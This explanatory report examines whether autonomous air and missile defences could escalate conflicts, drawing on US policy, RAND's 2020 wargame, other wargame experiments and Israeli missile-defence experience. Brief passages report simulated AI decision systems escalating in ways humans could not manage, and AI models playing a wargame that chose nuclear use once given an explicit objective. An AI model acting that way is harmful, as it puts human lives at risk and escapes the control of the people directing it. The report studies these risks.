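# Autonomous Defensive Weapons and the Risk of Escalation

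## What automatic defences do and how they could escalate a conflict

An automatic air or missile defence is a weapon that can find an incoming missile, drone or aircraft, choose it as a target and fire on it without a person approving that particular shot. This is called autonomous defensive engagement. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to protect ships and bases against attacks that arrive too fast, or in numbers too large, for a crew to handle one by one. Deterrence researchers ask whether such a shot could start a war or make an existing one worse. The weapon fires only at what comes towards it, so the answer depends largely on what that object is, who owns it and how the owner interprets its loss.

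### From detection to firing

An engagement has six steps. A radar or other sensor detects an object. Software tracks it by joining successive detections into a path with a speed, height and heading. The software then classifies the object by comparing its path, its radar echo and any reply to an electronic identification signal with stored descriptions of missiles and aircraft. The next step is to decide whether the object meets the conditions for firing and which weapon should engage it. The weapon then fires, and sensors check whether the target has broken up. If it is still flying, the system may fire again.

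Classification is the weak point of automatic defences because radar measures position and motion well but cannot measure intention, and often cannot show whether anyone is aboard. If the software mislabels an object, the system applies its firing rule to the wrong label.

With a human in the loop, the system fires only after a person approves the shot. With a human on the loop, it fires unless a person watching stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the engagement after the crew switches the system on. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these arrangements to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Using a semi-autonomous weapon is not autonomous defensive engagement, because a person has picked the target.

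How much control an operator has over a weapon is often a setting rather than a fixed property of the machine. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an attack drone. Its maker, Anduril, markets it with an operator on the loop, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target. A defensive battery may likewise wait for approval one day and fire without it the next, and an adversary cannot easily tell which setting is in use.

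Three American systems often come up in this debate. Aegis links a warship's radars, computers and missiles. Patriot is the US Army's mobile surface-to-air missile system. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. All three can, under set conditions, select and engage a target without a person triggering each shot, according to ARI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to guarantee human involvement in lethal engagements. Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then rules, so engineers can work out afterwards why a given input led to a shot. That is harder with newer machine-learning systems, whose behaviour outside their training conditions is difficult to predict. The main concern with the older systems is that a crew will trust a rule that fits the situation badly.

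### Why crews hand over the shot

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, give the usual reason for leaving people out, which is that they may have too little time to react to an attack with missiles or mortar shells. The following calculation shows how little time they may have, using illustrative figures that don't describe a real weapon.

Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 km away. At 300 m/s, a little under the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds. At 900 m/s, it arrives in about 28. The crew cannot use all of that time. Suppose they want to destroy the missile at least 5 km out, their interceptor averages 1,000 m/s, and the radar and computer need 10 seconds to track and classify the missile. The interceptor takes 5 seconds to reach the 5 km line, so it must launch 5 seconds before the missile gets there.

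| Illustration: missile first seen at 25 km | At 300 m/s | At 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile reaches the ship | 83 s | 28 s |
| Missile reaches the 5 km line | 67 s | 22 s |
| Latest moment to launch an interceptor | 62 s | 17 s |
| Time left for a person to decide | 52 s | 7 s |
| Time left if the crew wants a second try | 41 s | none |

The last row allows 3 seconds to check whether the first interceptor hit before the crew launches another. Against the faster missile, the steps would take eight seconds longer than the ship has, even if nobody deliberated, so the crew would have to launch two interceptors without waiting to see whether the first one hit.

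If four fast missiles arrive together and one officer has to approve each shot, the officer has less than 2 of the 7 seconds for each missile. ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, but would exempt time-critical defensive systems.

A supervisor on the loop faces the same time pressure and is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for errors. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) attributes this bias to overconfidence, because people who see a technology as a complete solution check it less. ARI concludes that supervisors under such pressure end up rubber-stamping the machine's decisions. A person in the loop does not guarantee a better result either, as shown when Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

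Slower targets leave much more time to respond. An aircraft at 250 m/s needs 100 seconds to cover 25 km, and a drone at 50 m/s needs more than eight minutes. A crew that sees one slow object far off has time to call it on the radio. Late detection and large numbers of drones push armed forces towards automatic fire against them. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, expects swarms to overwhelm people's ability to respond and those who face them to adopt more autonomy in response.

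### What US policy allows

The Pentagon accepts this reasoning. Its main directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), defines them as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before fielding.

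The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons from the senior review if they engage "materiel" targets to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks, and defend an installation with personnel or a platform with people on board. (A saturation attack sends too many missiles or drones at once for the defence to deal with individually.) These weapons must still pass testing and let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

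The 2023 revision widened the exception. The Department of Defense's earlier wording mentioned only manned installations and platforms. The newer text also covers networked defence, in which the weapon is away from the installation it protects. It also covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, as long as those weapons target equipment and not personnel, a change that Breaking Defense highlighted at the time. A navy could therefore put a self-firing gun on an uncrewed patrol boat without senior review, and send the boat into waters where the navy might hesitate to risk sailors.

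These provisions may have changed since. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks to troops and allies if a rewrite shortened testing or restricted operators' judgement.

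The US Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would require human supervision, a means to intervene or terminate, and a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). None of these provisions would require a person to approve each shot.

Officials sometimes describe the rules as stricter than they are. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's definition of operator-supervised weapons contradicts this, and a commentary in War on the Rocks notes that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that the department asks for human judgement about how, when, where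 and why to use the weapon. A commander can exercise that judgement well before the weapon fires, and circumstances may have changed by then.

### Three acts under one word

"Defensive" fire can mean destroying a missile or shell that an attacker has already launched, so the attacker loses a munition with nobody aboard. Altmann and Sauer have this kind of fire in mind when they describe the familiar automatic defences as weapons that are stationary or mounted on ships and trailers, fire at inanimate targets, and repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits.

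An automatic defence can also destroy a drone, an aircraft or a vessel. This is more serious because the target may have a crew and may not have been attacking. States send aircraft and boats close to other states' forces to watch, signal and annoy. The Pentagon's exception for "materiel" targets offers little help here because its text does not specify how it applies to equipment with people inside.

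Automatic defence can also mean firing back at the launcher. Altmann and Sauer observe that some advanced systems already target the source of incoming fire automatically, and that such systems blur the line between defence and offence. Return fire makes military sense because it may prevent the next salvo. But it is also an attack on the adversary's forces, quite possibly on the adversary's soil, and an automatic system can launch it before any commander has decided to strike there. On a plain reading, the US exception does not cover return fire, because it applies to weapons that intercept attacks.

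### Escalation and stability

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or extent of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing a significant limit. A government can therefore escalate a conflict by crossing a limit it did not know the other side had set.

Accidental escalation follows from an event that nobody intended. For example, an air-defence battery mistakes a neighbour's transport plane for a cruise missile and shoots it down, and the neighbour bombs the battery. Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act that the side responsible did not expect anyone to see as escalatory. For example, a government orders its ships to shoot down any surveillance drone that comes within 10 km and considers this routine, but the drone's owner treats the first loss as the start of a war.

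Automatic fire makes accidental and inadvertent escalation harder to tell apart, because nobody chose the particular shot. It helps to ask what the commanders meant the system to do. The Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, and any escalation that results is accidental. If the weapon hit the kind of object its commanders had set it to hit, they acted deliberately when they switched it on, and the escalation is inadvertent. Authors do not always separate the two, and Horowitz中 joins them in the phrase "accidental and inadvertent war". In RAND's 2020 wargame report, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, too, it is safer to classify escalation by what happened in the game than by the label used.

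Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis has reason to attack first out of fear of being attacked. Two fleets shadowing each other are in a stable position if each could absorb a first salvo and still fire back. Altmann and Sauer quote a 1985 definition from the Office of Technology Assessment, then an advisory body to the US Congress, under which a weapon is destabilising if it adds reasons to attack quickly, before leaders can collect reliable information and weigh their options.

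Horowitz uses "strategic stability" to mean a balance in which war begins or escalates only by deliberate choice. If a nervous gun crew shot down an aircraft, two nuclear powers with well-hidden missile submarines could still negotiate, because neither would fear losing its means of retaliation overnight. Altmann and Sauer use the term more broadly, to cover arms races as well. A claim that automatic weapons undermine strategic stability may therefore refer to an arms race over many years rather than to escalation during a crisis.

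### Three routes to a wider conflict

The simplest way an automatic defence could escalate a conflict is by firing on the wrong target, such as an airliner, a neutral ship or a military aircraft that was only passing. This would lead to war only if the victim's government rejected the explanation and chose force over protest. The record of mistaken shoot-downs gives some idea of how often governments do so. With an automatic system, the government responsible can say that nobody ordered the attack, which is a better excuse than a crew's error if the other side believes it and a worse one if it does not.

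A shot at the right target can also widen a conflict if the adversary misreads it. For example, a state might send a drone towards a warship as a probe, expecting a cautious captain to radio a warning before firing. If the ship's defences destroy the drone within seconds, the state may not realise that they were set to fire automatically, and may conclude that the captain or the captain's government has decided to fight. The ship's government may think that little has happened and be slow to offer reassurance.

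Fear of automatic weapons can escalate a conflict before anyone fires. A government may prefer to strike first if it expects to lose a fight at machine speed, where detection, decision and firing happen too fast for people to approve each step. Horowitz lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the possible threats to strategic stability. The strength of this fear should depend on which defensive act the weapon can perform. A system that fires automatically at launchers gives the adversary an obvious reason to destroy it early. A system that can only stop incoming missiles seems less threatening, but it can still cause fear because a shield that blunts retaliation makes it less risky for its owner to strike first. Missile defence raised this worry during the Cold War, and the superpowers agreed to limit it.

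## RAND's 2020 wargame and what it shows

No two nuclear powers have fought a war with large numbers of autonomous weapons, so researchers who want to know how such a war might begin have turned to wargames, in which people play the governments or commanders on each side. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* draws on one of these games. Yuna Huh Wong and eight co-authors wrote it for RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. Deterrence has so far meant people dissuading other people from some action, and the paper examines how it would change if machines made some of the decisions, and made them at machine speed. It covers only conventional crises and conflicts, and RAND describes the work as exploratory.

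Wong described the setting in an interview, RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the game, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their weapons.

### The game, move by move

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy foundation, described the game in December 2020. China opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that supported Chinese decisions in the game. The carrier was not modern enough to depend much on Laoshi, so the attack had little effect.

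Japan and the United States then held a large joint exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. They set the missile defences on their warships to full autonomy. China watched the exercise but took no other action.

China instead applied pressure elsewhere, and its AI sent one destroyer to blockade a Japanese port. The American side could not see the point of the move, and the blockade failed. China then took a harder line and began unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. During this campaign, its forces sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.

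Japan and the United States sent out anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. Up to this point nobody had died. The two allies then decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets near the Senkakus. The ships' missile defences engaged the incoming missiles, but the fleets still suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory and the game ended, though the American side said its next step might have been to attack China's carriers.

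Before the game, Wong's team speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring or even noticing. The losses of the cargo ship and the aircraft came fairly close to that. Wong recalled that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature" and that the game was different for the players afterwards.

### What RAND concluded

Players in RAND's wargame used autonomy settings as signals. A commander who puts a ship's defences on full autonomy shows an adversary that no hesitant officer will hold fire at the last moment. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) takes up this idea with a hypothetical naval blockade by uncrewed vessels that fire on anything coming within a set distance. Such a blockade works as a tripwire if the weapons behave predictably and the approaching side knows this. If that side doesn't know or believe it, its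 ships may sail in. Sacks therefore recommends testing such weapons openly, although armed forces have strong reasons to keep their capabilities secret.

In RAND's game, the signal neither provoked China nor stopped it from acting. China may have understood the tripwire and avoided it, since it next moved against a port rather than the fleet. It may equally have missed the signal, because autonomy settings are hard to see from outside.

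RAND also judged that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. An attacker who sinks a crewed ship kills people and must expect retaliation, whereas a lost drone costs its owner only money. China's choice of targets in the game is consistent with this. Yet RAND found that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. These findings could both be true if, for example, Japan accepted an uncrewed American ship as proof of commitment while China still saw little risk in sinking it.

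Wong and her colleagues compared forces by whether people or machines make most of the decisions and whether people or machines are mostly present on the battlefield. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, the least dangerous mix has people deciding and machines exposed to attack, because people can stop to think and the loss of a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. Japan and the United States mostly fought this way. The most dangerous mix has machines deciding and people exposed, because a decision nobody reviewed can then kill people. China came closest to this, with AI directing its operations and crews aboard its older vessels.

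The comparison is plausible, but the game gives it limited support. The two sides differed in their aims as well as their machines, since China was trying to change the regional order and its opponents were trying to preserve it. A challenger tends to make the escalatory moves whatever equipment it has. The safer mix also had a drawback, because Japan and the United States reacted while China decided when to escalate. And if adversaries find uncrewed craft easier to attack, a fleet of them may suffer more attacks, even though each attack matters less. RAND's view that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines are deployed in front is therefore in tension with its own finding about crewed deterrents.

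### Whether speed caused the escalation

RAND's most directly relevant finding for automatic defences is that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame". Wong said in her interview that "the machines escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". Neither she nor RAND's public summary identified the event that escalated.

Speed caused the escalation only if something happened too fast for people to intervene and they would probably have acted differently with more time. Few of the game's turning points meet both conditions. The blockade was slow, and the American side had time to study it but still could not work out what the Chinese AI was trying to achieve. Japan and the United States decided to sink the submarine after a series of provocations. The missile attack was retaliation for that sinking, and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation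 does not attribute it to a machine acting before anyone could object.

That leaves the cargo ship and the anti-submarine aircraft. Chinese AI had a part in the campaign against shipping, and it may have selected the cargo ship before a commander could consider the consequences. An automatic air defence may have shot down the aircraft. If so, the game contains one case in which autonomous defensive engagement began a chain of events that ended in human deaths. But RAND does not describe either attack as automatic. It instead blames the two sides' differing views of the blockade and the submarine campaign, the difficulty of understanding the machines' reasoning, and the low psychological barrier to attacking something with nobody aboard. None of these depends on speed, since a slow AI or a Chinese admiral who considered unmanned craft acceptable targets could have made the same choices.

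"Inadvertent" describes the escalation better than "speed" does. If China regarded attacks on uncrewed craft as low-risk, it acted deliberately and misjudged how its opponents would respond. RAND's summary lists several causes of inadvertent escalation besides speed, including the difference between machine decision-making and human understanding, and armed forces' inexperience with these systems. The baffling blockade is a good example of the first.

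The automatic missile defences drew no reaction during the exercise. In the final exchange they fired at missiles that China had already launched, and no automatic intercept in the Foundation's account caused either side to escalate. The Foundation considers air and missile defences less worrying than offensive systems operating at the same speed, especially when a person can intervene, but it warns that the defences could shoot down a civilian aircraft by mistake.

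### How far one game can be trusted

Even if RAND had identified a moment when speed mattered, a single game could not show that speed caused the escalation. Testing that would require a second set of players to face the same crisis without autonomous weapons, to see whether they escalated less. The outcome may also have depended on the players, since a more cautious Chinese team might have stopped after the failed blockade.

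The wargame also cannot confirm how autonomous weapons would behave. Its weapons belonged to an imagined future, so the designers or the players had to decide what they would do. When an imaginary AI escalates, it is because someone judged that a real one would. That judgement may be well informed, but it is an assumption built into the game.

Wong told RAND's interviewer that games help people find possibilities that had not occurred to them, a point she credited to the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling. She did not design the exercise as a proof. An article in War on the Rocks likewise argues that a game played once or twice is valuable partly for how players reach their decisions. By that standard RAND's game was useful. It drew attention to uncrewed craft as tempting targets, and to the possibility that people on the other side will see no meaning in an AI's cautious or clever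 move. The game cannot be used to estimate how likely such a crisis is. RAND recommended further games and asked planners to evaluate the potential of new systems to cause escalation.

### Games with comparison groups

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried to make the missing comparison. In *Algorithmic Stability* (2024), they objected that claims about AI and instability rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and wargames meant to illustrate a problem. They ran two tabletop exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security.

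All the players advised Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally Orange had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its national security institutions, and the other learned only that Purple had such systems. Everything else was the same for both groups. Purple's moves followed a script, unknown to the players, that made the crisis worse in each of three rounds. The first round was a stand-off. In the second, Purple struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third, it attacked Green's own satellites, early-warning radars, airfields and ports.

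The two groups mostly behaved alike. In the opening round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, and CSIS found no statistically significant difference in the kinds of response or in their overall severity. The groups also did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. The exception was the third round, when players who did not know Purple's AI capabilities chose a stronger conventional response. They argued for "escalating to de-escalate", hoping that greater force would make up for what they did not know.

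That result could be due to chance. CSIS reports about six comparisons of this kind. If they were independent and used the customary 5 per cent threshold, the chance of finding at least one difference by luck alone would be roughly one in four. With 29 players, the games could also have missed real differences. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations and more players from outside the United States.

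CSIS goes further than the games' design allows when it treats the lack of differences between the groups as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games tested the effect of knowing about the AI, not the effect of the AI itself. CSIS suggests adding a group that faces no AI in future games. The script fixed Purple's behaviour, so no machine could escalate faster than its owners wished, and the players were not supervising a weapon that fired on its own. The games therefore neither confirm nor refute RAND's finding about speed, but they suggest that uncertainty about an adversary's automation could harden a government's response once fighting has started.

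A larger experiment dealt more directly with automatic fire. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 people with national security backgrounds into 48 teams advising the US president. Small Chinese militia vessels confront an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and the teams recommend whether to forbid a new AI-enabled weapon, use it only for targeting or let it fire automatically. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and also varied how well trained the crew was. In the second move, the president has used the weapon regardless of the teams' advice, and it has misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. China then either escalates or tries to preserve the status quo.

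China's posture had a detectable effect on what the teams chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. Teams that had favoured aggressive actions before the misfire did so again afterwards in 94 per cent of cases, and 65 per cent of the teams that had first leaned towards de-escalation turned aggressive. Every team experienced the misfire, so there is no comparison group to show whether it caused that shift. The players also belonged to the side that had fired by mistake, so the experiment cannot show how the victims' government would respond.

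These gaps are common in the field, according to *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026). League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, call for games designed like scientific experiments, with controlled variables, specific hypotheses and enough repetitions to measure the effect of chance. Most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed fell short of this. They also say that games give players a strong bias towards action that real governments do not have, which would inflate escalation in any of the games described here.

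League and Dawson's own trial, with AI models as players, shows that a detail of the set-up can greatly affect the outcome. Two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute avoided war, and did so again when one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts instead gave that state an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have found the cause. But RAND's game also began with a stated aim, as China declared that it would impose its will on the region. Part of the escalation may have come from that aim rather than from the machines.

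AI players make it easy to repeat a wargame many times, but it is uncertain how well they substitute for people. When Lamparth and colleagues ran their crisis scenario with OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the results. League and Dawson warn that running one model a thousand times will reproduce its biases in every run.

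A direct test of RAND's finding would give every team the same crisis and aims, and vary only whether a ship's defences need a person's approval to fire. Some teams would have to play the government whose aircraft the ship shoots down. Neither CSIS nor Lamparth and colleagues gave their players that role.

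## Whether machine speed makes striking first more tempting

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, argued in "When Speed Kills" (2019) that speed could lead to escalation in a real crisis. A year later, RAND reported that speed had led to escalation in its wargame. Horowitz's argument rests on what leaders fear and does not require a weapon to malfunction. It covers all kinds of autonomous weapons, many of them offensive, so it applies only partly to missile defences.

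### From faster weapons to earlier attacks

The argument starts from autonomous weapons' greater operational speed and the reduced human control over choices on the battlefield, two properties Horowitz identifies in *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the summary of a 2019 talk. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) explain in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that an autonomous aircraft may spot and avoid air defences sooner than a piloted one, and that many small gains of this kind let a whole force fight at a faster tempo. A slower opponent could then lose before its leaders realise that they are losing.

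Leaders who expect to be defeated before they can decide how to respond have a reason to act early. They may attack first or loosen the rules for using their own weapons. For nuclear forces, Horowitz and colleagues list further automation of the launch process, higher alert levels and giving field commanders authority to launch in advance. Another option is to launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack instead of waiting for the first warheads to land. All of these protect a government against such a defeat, but they also leave less time to discover that an alarm was false. Horowitz adds that people under time pressure rely more on intuition and less on deliberation.

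The uncertainty that frightens leaders can also make them hesitate to strike first. In *Article Review 137*, which covers the journal issue that carried "When Speed Kills", Grauer (2020) notes that Horowitz saw two reasons for hesitation. Leaders may doubt that their own autonomous weapons will work, and they do not know how the adversary has programmed its weapons to respond. Horowitz identified pressures both to strike first and to hold back, but did not measure either.

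History gives more support to the counter-pressure. Horowitz and colleagues cite a 1995 article by the political scientist Dan Reiter, whose title states that pre-emptive wars "almost never happen". Grauer describes Caitlin Talmadge's study of Cold War weapons and escalation, which found that new technology rarely created a reason to escalate by itself and more often accelerated pressures that had political or military causes. People made the decisions in those cases, so the pattern could be different at machine speed. Still, the cases suggest that a government with no other reason to fear an attack is unlikely to start a war just because its rival has bought faster weapons.

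### Flash crashes and flash wars

Escalation at machine speed might lead to war without any leader choosing it. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of armed drones close to each other during a political crisis. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack. If it mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, it may counter-attack, and the other swarm will respond. Neither side can test beforehand how the two swarms will interact.

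A flash war is a hypothetical fight in which opposing automated systems react to each other faster than people can stop them. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Paul Scharre compared it to the sudden stock market crashes that trading algorithms have caused. The best known was on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by more than 9 per cent within minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* traces it to a large sale of futures contracts, after which high-frequency trading programs passed falling assets rapidly back and forth. Human investors made the crash worse by selling too. Altmann and Sauer give a harmless example from 2011, when the pricing programs of two Amazon booksellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million.

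These cases show that automated systems can produce an absurd result together even if each follows its own rule correctly, so testing each one separately is not enough. They are less convincing as a model of war, because a program can make thousands of trades a minute, while a weapon has to reach its target and eventually runs out of ammunition. However, a missile strike can't be reversed the way an exchange can cancel mistaken trades.

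Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too fast. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military equivalent. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If this measure rose too quickly, automated systems on all sides would pause or reduce offensive action, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening.

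The Center acknowledges that an exchange imposes its circuit breaker on every trader, but no authority can impose one on states at war. It also accepts that an aggressor might make gains while staying below the trigger. Verification may be even harder. Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomy can come down to a checkbox in a weapon's software, which the owner could change back minutes after an inspection. They suggest secure recorders that store the data passing between a weapon and its operators. Investigators could use these records afterwards, but a commander in the middle of a crisis still would not know whether the other side's weapons had stopped.

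### When striking first pays

A simple calculation can illustrate how speed and defence change the incentive to attack. A government thinks its rival may be about to strike. If the government strikes first, it suffers a loss A from the war that follows. If it waits, it suffers a larger loss B when the rival attacks and nothing when the rival does not. If the government believes the chance of attack is p, its expected loss from waiting is p × B, so striking first has the smaller expected loss when p is greater than A/B.

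| Illustration | Cost of striking first (A) | Cost of waiting and being attacked (B) | Striking first pays if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Faster attacks do more damage | 20 | 100 | 0.2 |
| A defence blunts the rival's first blow | 20 | 25 | 0.8 |
| The defence also blunts retaliation | 5 | 25 | 0.2 |
| Attacks are faster, but so is retaliation | 60 | 100 | 0.6 |

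Under the starting assumptions, the government would strike first only if it thought an attack more likely than not. Faster attacks lower that threshold to one chance in five, which illustrates Horowitz's argument. If the rival has the same low threshold, each government's fear of attack increases the other's, because each knows that a modest suspicion would be enough to make the other strike.

Speed makes a first strike more tempting only when it helps the attacker more than it helps the side that responds. As the last row shows, an attacker gains little from moving first if the rival's weapons can survive a surprise attack and return fire automatically.

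An automatic defence can likewise make striking first less or more tempting. It weakens the enemy's first strike, which raises the threshold to 0.8 and lets the government wait despite considerable uncertainty. But if the same defence also protects the government from retaliation, attacking becomes much less dangerous and the threshold falls back to 0.2. Besides attacking or waiting, real leaders can disperse their forces or telephone the other side, and a defence that makes waiting safer gives them time to do so.

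### Iron Dome and the exchanges with Iran

Most of the practical evidence about whether interception calms conflicts comes from Israel. In November 2012 Israel fought a seven-day air campaign in Gaza while Iron Dome, its defence against short-range rockets, protected its towns. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, observed that Israel did not launch a ground invasion, as it had in 2008–2009. Bermant (2026), in *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War*, credits Iron Dome with removing the need for a ground invasion. That is plausible, but the two campaigns differed in other ways, and Israel invaded Gaza in 2014 with Iron Dome in service.

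There is better evidence that interception spares lives. The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest* analyses a weekend of rocket fire by Palestinian Islamic Jihad. About a third of the rockets reached the skies over Israeli cities, and Iron Dome reportedly stopped 97 per cent of those. That means about one in every 100 rockets fired got through, when about 33 would have without interception. The barrage injured one Israeli for every 294 rockets, compared with one for every 12 in 2021 and every 40 in 2014. Interception cannot explain all of the variation, since Iron Dome was operating in all three years. The article also credits warnings and shelters.

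Fewer casualties may reduce the pressure on a government to retaliate, but they also reduce the pressure to stop fighting. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, has described how the Israeli public first supports a war and then grows impatient as deaths mount. Almendron's *How Iron Dome missile defense buys time for Israel* cites him to show how Iron Dome has made the home front more resilient and so changed leaders' calculations. Interception gives leaders more time, which they can use for diplomacy or for a longer campaign.

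The strongest example of a calming effect comes from April 2024. After Israel killed senior Iranian officers in Damascus, Iran launched about 320 missiles and drones at Israel, and the Israeli military reported that the defenders had stopped 99 per cent. President Biden reportedly advised the Israeli prime minister to "take the win", and Israel limited its reply to a small strike. Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, explained at the time that the result gave everyone a way to step back, since Iran could claim it had punished Israel for the killings and Israel could claim it had defeated the attack. The Israeli government would have found a small reply much harder to justify if hundreds of Israelis had died.

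Interception was only part of the reason so few people were hurt. Fetter and Wright (2025) estimate that Israel stopped 80 to 85 per cent of the missiles its defences engaged in April and in a second Iranian attack that October. They attribute the low damage mainly to inaccurate missiles with conventional warheads, public warnings, and Iran's decision not to concentrate on densely populated areas. The defence was also not wholly automatic. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that French and British aircraft shot down drones, so the episode is evidence about interception in general. A human-approved shot that destroys the same missile should have a similar calming effect. Automatic firing adds to that effect only when people would be too slow to stop the attack.

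Israel's defences may have had the opposite effect in June 2025, when it attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Bermant argues that confidence in its missile shield strengthened Israel's belief that it could absorb the retaliation. This resembles the fourth row of the table, where a defence leaves an attacker with less to fear from retaliation. However, Israel had other reasons to attack. It had already destroyed much of Iran's air defence, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) stresses the importance of air control to Israeli strategy. The attack was also a deliberate attempt to destroy a future threat, so it does not show that fear of an imminent strike forced Israel to attack.

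Iranian retaliation during the 12-day war killed at least 33 Israelis. Bermant considers the shield far less successful than in 2024, because it stopped 86 per cent of missiles, compared with 99 per cent of missiles and drones in 2024. Including drones in the 2024 figure may explain much of that gap, since Fetter and Wright's estimate for missiles alone that year is close to 86 per cent. The larger problem was that the war severely depleted Israel's supply of interceptors.

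Lawfare's *Missile Defense in the Israel-Hamas War* had argued that missile defence reduced the chance of direct conflict between the United States and Iran and would continue to do so. The two countries nevertheless went to war after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *After the strike* (Rand and Talmadge, 2026) discussed the dangers of the operation days later. In March, +972 Magazine's *Iron Dome* argued that Israel's defences had radically reduced the losses that come with going to war. By July, *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) had linked a pause in the fighting to dwindling American stocks of interceptors for Patriot and for THAAD, a high-altitude defence against ballistic missiles. If that is right, missile defence may make a government more willing to fight while stocks are full and less willing as they run out.

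### How fast a war can run

Sceptics of flash war point out that missiles take time to fly however quickly a computer decides. At 900 m/s, a missile needs a little over nine minutes to cover 500 km. Automation that cuts the decision from five minutes to one second would shorten each step in an exchange from about 14 minutes to about 9, which still leaves leaders some time to intervene. Over 50 km, the flight takes under a minute, so the same change would shorten each step from about six minutes to one. Machine speed therefore matters most where forces are close together, as with opposing fleets or Altmann and Sauer's swarms. It also matters in cyberspace, where attacks have almost no flight time. Horowitz and colleagues warn that an autonomous cyber weapon could stray into an adversary's strategic military networks and provoke a wider response.

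Armed forces also want control over their weapons. Horowitz argues that leaders dislike limiting their options in a crisis, and that militaries test their systems because they need them to work. Competition could weaken this restraint. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority only for things "that go faster than human reaction time". He conceded that the United States might have to reconsider if a rival were willing to delegate more. Work's exception already covers missile defence, so the desire for control is a better safeguard against automated offensive weapons than against automatic interception.

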